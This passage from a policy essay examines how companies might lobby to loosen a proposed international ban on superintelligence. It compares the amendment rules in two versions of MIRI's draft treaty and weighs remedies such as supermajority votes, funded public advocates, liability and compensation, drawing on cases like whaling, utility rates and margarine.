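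Officials who foresee this may refuse exemptions that would do some good. Suppose a banned laboratory technique could end an epidemic within a year. Everyone might prefer to allow it for that year and then ban it again, but an amendment body that expects the exemption to become permanent may reasonably refuse. Coate and Morris call this a political failure, because another possible policy would have made everyone better off.

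### When the builders ought to win

Some loosenings, like the relaxation of the gene-splicing rules, would probably be improvements, but the formula counts every one as a defeat for the public. Suppose the 1% yearly chance of ending a ban consists of a 0.7% chance that good evidence shows it is no longer needed and a 0.3% chance that the builders win without such evidence. The ban will almost certainly end within a thousand years, but in seven cases out of ten it will end for a good reason.

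A ban also needs to last only as long as the danger does. If people can develop a reliable defence against engineered viruses within 50 years, a ban with a 1% yearly chance of loosening has a 39% chance of being loosened too early. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 5%. For Goertzel's 200-year Nanny, the chance would be 87% at the higher rate and 18% at the lower one. These risks are serious, but early loosening is far from certain.

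Evidence won't always settle whether a loosening is right. People living 300 years from now might fully understand a 1% risk of catastrophe and still accept it for much longer lives. If the builders hadn't manipulated them, this would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, even if the founders would have been horrified. But the people making that choice would also be accepting the risk for everyone born later, who could not vote on it or undo it.

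## Where builders would press on an AI-enforced ban, and which safeguards help

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that bans superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The treaty includes a procedure for amending the ban and relies on governments and human inspectors to enforce it. Nobody has written an amendment procedure for an AI guardian, but a guardian could take over the inspectors' work without changing how countries amend the rules, so a builder would have much the same ways to loosen the ban.

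The proposed treaty has two versions with different voting rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the other version, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the November rules.

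Both versions limit training, the process by which an AI system learns from data, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run uses. They forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Those wanting to build banned systems would therefore include established companies with customers and revenue, which can afford to lobby.

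### The routes to loosening

| Change | Web draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the training limit or alter a definition | Majority of council members voting | Technical body decides, but the US or China can veto |
| Exempt an activity | Two thirds of the council | Technical body decides, but the US or China can veto |
| Make an emergency change | Director-General alone, for 30 days | The same |
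| Amend the main text | Every party accepts, or none objects within 90 days of a council recommendation | The US and China agree |
| Approve a mid-sized training run | No reply within 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing |

The web draft's council has 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto here, and the other ten serve two-year terms. The Director-General, who runs the treaty's agency, proposes technical changes. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six countries could raise the training limit worldwide even if the United States and China both objected.

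Exemptions are harder to get than a higher limit. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the Director-General has to consider the activity safe and two thirds of the council has to agree, which probably means ten votes. It could therefore take ten votes to let one medical company train a large model, but only six to raise the limit so that everybody can. A builder that failed to get an exemption could ask for a higher limit instead.

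Changing a definition might attract even less notice than raising the limit. The draft counts operations in two ways, as a plain total and as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and uses whichever figure is higher. In the second count, an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one. If the council changed "higher" to "lower", a company that trained with 8-bit numbers could do twice as much training while the limit stayed at 10²⁴.

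Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, amending the main text requires a third of the parties to support considering a proposal and every party to accept it. But if the council recommends the proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a government that never reads it counts as a supporter. One party paying attention can still block the proposal, so a builder would want to use this route only for a change that looked dull.

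The 90-day rule closely resembles one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, the convention's *Article XV Amendments* treats silence as approval only for technical or administrative changes to the annexes. Changing the main text requires a conference at which most parties vote in favour and none votes against, followed by ratification. The web draft leaves out this distinction.

Governments have used the chemical weapons procedure to loosen rules in sensible ways. One change, listed by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade, took effect in 2000 and concerned transfers of up to 5 milligrams of a toxin for medical use. In 2004 Libya wanted to turn a former chemical weapons plant at Rabta into a factory for AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis drugs. In the cable *Approval of Technical Change to Allow Conversion of Rabta Facility*, Javits, the American ambassador to the convention's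 agency, reported that diplomats won over Russia and a few other holdouts late in the council's session. Germany then warned that it might have to object only because its parliament might not have time to review the change over Christmas. A builder with a worse proposal could also time it so that the 90 days for objections fell over a holiday.

In the web draft, a builder's easiest route is a technical change by council majority. It takes the fewest votes and can be finished in a day, and few voters would follow an argument about how to count operations. The builder would have to persuade the Director-General to propose the change, but an exemption would also need the Director-General's approval.

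In the November version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each can veto any change. Scher and colleagues say this makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax it. That is true if a company has won over only one of the two governments. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of favouring a loosening in a given year. If the two chances are independent, both will favour it in only 1% of years. But a recession or a promising medical discovery could sway both at once, and then the figure might be close to 10%. Every other country would share the danger without a vote, and according to the May 2026 summary, the council may never grow beyond two members.

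The easiest route for a builder in this version is probably an exemption. The builder has to persuade only the Director-General, who can declare an activity safe, and the exemption stands unless Washington or Beijing vetoes it. Recalling a lenient Director-General takes both governments, so either one could keep that person in office by refusing.

The November version, by Scher and colleagues, closes one route for builders by requiring written approval for mid-sized training runs. In the web draft, a run can go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, much as American companies could once sell a drug if the FDA didn't respond within 60. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, but if it forgets to, the run can go ahead.

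Both versions let the Director-General change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Neither version requires an emergency change to make the rules stricter. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half speed, can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, or roughly 130 times the limit. A model trained under a loosened limit would still exist after the change lapsed. Allowing emergency changes only when they tighten the rules would fix this.

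The ban can also weaken without anyone deciding to loosen it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. They would restrict research to slow this down. If it continued at that rate anyway, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after four years what once took 81 times as much. Somebody therefore has to keep lowering the limit, and a builder can weaken the ban by preventing that. In the November version, the builder needs only one friendly government, because that government can veto a lower limit.

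### Harder votes for loosening

These problems suggest requiring a simple majority to tighten the ban and a supermajority to loosen it. The three-quarters rule that protected the whaling moratorium is the best real-world evidence for supermajorities, though whaling was also a shrinking industry.

Suppose each of 15 council members has a 30% chance of voting for a loosening that the evidence does not support, and a 70% chance of voting for one that the evidence supports. The table's figures are for members who decide independently and vote once a year.

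| Votes needed | Bad loosening passes in one vote | Within 100 years | Good loosening passes in one vote | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 5% | 99% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 0.4% | 31% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 12 (three quarters) | 0.01% | 1% | 30% | 83% |
| 15 (everyone) | Almost never | Under 0.001% | 0.5% | 2% |

Requiring three quarters to agree looks much better when supporters can try repeatedly than it does in a single vote. A good proposal usually passes within a few years, while a bad one usually keeps failing for a century. Requiring everyone to agree blocks both good and bad proposals.

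Real members would be less independent than this. A rich state could pay several of them, and a member who rejected good evidence one year might well reject it the next. The rule should also count all 15 members, so that a builder can't win by waiting until its opponents are away.

### Separating the regulator from the industry

Keeping promotion and regulation in different agencies removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the American nuclear case shows that a president can undo much of the benefit. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, discusses another example, the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Many people consider it a typical captured agency, but Christopher Carrigan found that pressure to favour the industry also came from voters and legislators, who had given the agency aims that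 were hard to reconcile.

A council of the United States and China would itself have this problem, because both governments want their own AI companies to succeed. The web draft's 15 members would include countries with no large AI company, but those countries might sell their votes cheaply, as some seem to have done over whaling. The web draft also lets its agency take voluntary contributions for work that includes promoting "beneficial uses of safe AI", which should be another organisation's job.

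The evidence for limiting moves between industry and regulator is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study led by Ed deHaan found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps because winning cases impressed future employers. An official who decides on exemptions is more like a patent examiner, since the easiest way to please a builder is to grant the exemption.

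A strict limit would also shut out experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. If nobody who had worked for an AI company could advise the council, it would depend even more on what the companies told it. Paying departing officials to stay out of the industry for a few years would cost little by comparison and wouldn't prevent the agency from hiring experts.

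### Paying somebody to argue for the public

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) proposed giving public interest groups power in regulation alongside the agency and the industry. It noted that standard remedies for capture, such as rotating staff and limiting officials' discretion, also make it harder for regulators and firms to cooperate. An outside group can watch the regulator without disrupting that cooperation.

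The watchdog group doesn't have to attend every meeting. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an Australian consumer federation that had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It asked for drafts and minutes from some of the other committees, and could cause political trouble if it found that the standards body had hidden something. However, they called their own argument "purely theoretical", and *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimated the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. An industry could also try to capture the watchdog.

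Better evidence comes from American electricity prices. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have set up public offices to represent consumers when a utility asks to raise its rates. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) studied 1,349 rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. Regulators in states with an advocate set the allowed return on shareholders' money 0.45 percentage points lower, which cut the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. An advocate's office typically cost $1 million to $2 million a year and employed 10 to 15 people.

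States chose whether to have an advocate, so the ones that did may already have been friendlier to consumers. Fremeth and colleagues tried to account for this by following states over time and using a statistical method meant to isolate the advocate's effect.

One case shows how an advocate can change a decision. In 2006 the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11% return. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The regulator allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

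RMI, an energy research organisation, estimates the effect on household bills at about $42 a year. Few people would hire a lawyer to save $42, and Olson expected such diffuse interests to go undefended. A treaty organisation could easily afford a few million dollars a year for an advocate for them.

The advocates' success depended on legal powers that MIRI's drafts don't provide. The utilities had to show them all the evidence they gave the regulator, and the regulator had to justify its decision or risk losing in court. An advocate might achieve little without a right to see a builder's test results and a court that could overturn an unreasoned decision.

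Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh argue in *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* (2016) that firms respond to more opposition in hearings by investing more in building support of their own. A builder with $10 billion at stake could spend far more on this than a utility arguing over half a percentage point.

### Expiry dates, liability and compensation

If a permission expires unless the amendment body renews it, the ban applies again by default. This works best for ongoing activities, such as running a dangerous laboratory. It works badly for training an AI system or publishing the design of a virus, because the harm can outlast the permission. Builders that have spent heavily under a temporary exemption will also fight hard to renew it, as Coate and Morris's model predicts. The amendment body could reduce that pressure by refusing to let them build expensive,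 specialised plants under a short permission.

Another approach is to let builders go ahead but make them pay for any harm. But a firm that can't pay for all the damage it might do has too little reason to prevent it, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a company worth $50 billion wants to build the machine from the earlier lobbying example, which has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The company can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that eliminated the danger. Insurance doesn't solve this, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. Builders can also lobby for a limit on what they owe. Congress has capped the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents since 1957.

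A bond, which is money the builder deposits in advance, has the same limit if it is meant to cover the disaster. It is more useful for punishing misconduct that inspectors can discover before a disaster happens. A company that would lose a $5 billion deposit for hiding a test result has a strong reason not to hide it, provided it thinks the inspectors would find out.

The amendment body could instead pay builders to accept the ban. Scher and colleagues would let chip owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work, and they note that the US government would have to compensate owners if it seized the chips. These terms cover the equipment but not the profits the companies had hoped to make.

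Fully compensating the five firms in the lobbying example would cost $50 billion, half of the expected harm. Invested at 4% interest, the same sum would instead pay them $2 billion a year indefinitely, or 25 cents a year for each person alive. That would be a good bargain if it worked, but other companies would claim that they too had been about to build the machine, and a firm that took a single payment could then start lobbying again.

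Annual payments that stop when the ban ends would give the firms a reason to defend it. Wansley's *Virtuous Capture* recommends a similar approach when powerful groups block a justified rule. A legislature can create new interest groups, or change what existing ones want, so that some group profits from the rule in the long run.

### When the ban lasts too long

People who profit from a ban may also defend it after the danger has gone, as American dairy farmers did with margarine. In 1902 Congress put a tax of 10 cents a pound on margarine coloured to look like butter, supposedly to prevent fraud, although an honest label would have done that. The tax lasted until 1950, and Wisconsin, a leading dairy state, banned yellow margarine until 1967.

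Keeping a ban on superintelligence too long could do far more harm. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI. If a safe system could prevent 5 million deaths a year, 50 million people would die because a ban lasted ten years longer than necessary. Most of them would not know they had a stake in ending the ban, just as most future patients do not know they would gain from faster drug approval. The ban's defenders might include companies selling older AI systems, inspectors who would lose their jobs and governments that feared a rival's progress.

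The conditions for lifting the ban give these defenders plenty of room to argue for keeping it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They say world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. They leave the details open, so a few determined dissenters could deny that a consensus existed, and unemployment might never go away.

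Several of the safeguards make an unnecessary ban harder to lift. Under a three-quarters rule, four of the 15 members can keep it in force, and a veto lets one country do it. Annual payments give former builders the same motive as the dairy farmers. An advocate whose only job is to defend the ban will keep defending it even if it is unnecessary. Holburn found in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* that Democratic state governments were more likely to create consumer advocates when they were less sure of re-election, which fits the idea that they wanted to protect their policies from later governments. The founders of a technology ban could create an advocate for the same reason, and so protect a ban that was a mistake.

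Paid breaks between jobs and a separate agency for promotion carry much less of this risk, because they don't make a justified loosening harder to pass. Permissions that expire don't either, unless builders need many years of certainty before they can invest.

Some delay is worth accepting if loosening a ban too early could kill everyone, since a later vote can end an unnecessary ban but can't bring anyone back. But people who die waiting can't be brought back either, so the amendment body needs some pressure to act. A second public advocate could speak for people the ban harms, such as patients. Moss and Carpenter list a proposal to have the White House office that reviews new regulations also review agencies' failure to act, and an amendment body could similarly be required to justify keeping a ban. Both of MIRI's versions call for a review conference every three years, which would be a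 natural time to do this.

The founders could also agree in advance on tests that would show the danger had passed. If independent laboratories confirmed the results, the vote needed to loosen the ban could fall from three quarters to a simple majority. In the 15-member example, that would raise a good proposal's chance of passing in a single vote from 30% to 95%. Builders would then have a strong reason to influence the laboratories, so the amendment body would have to choose and pay them itself.
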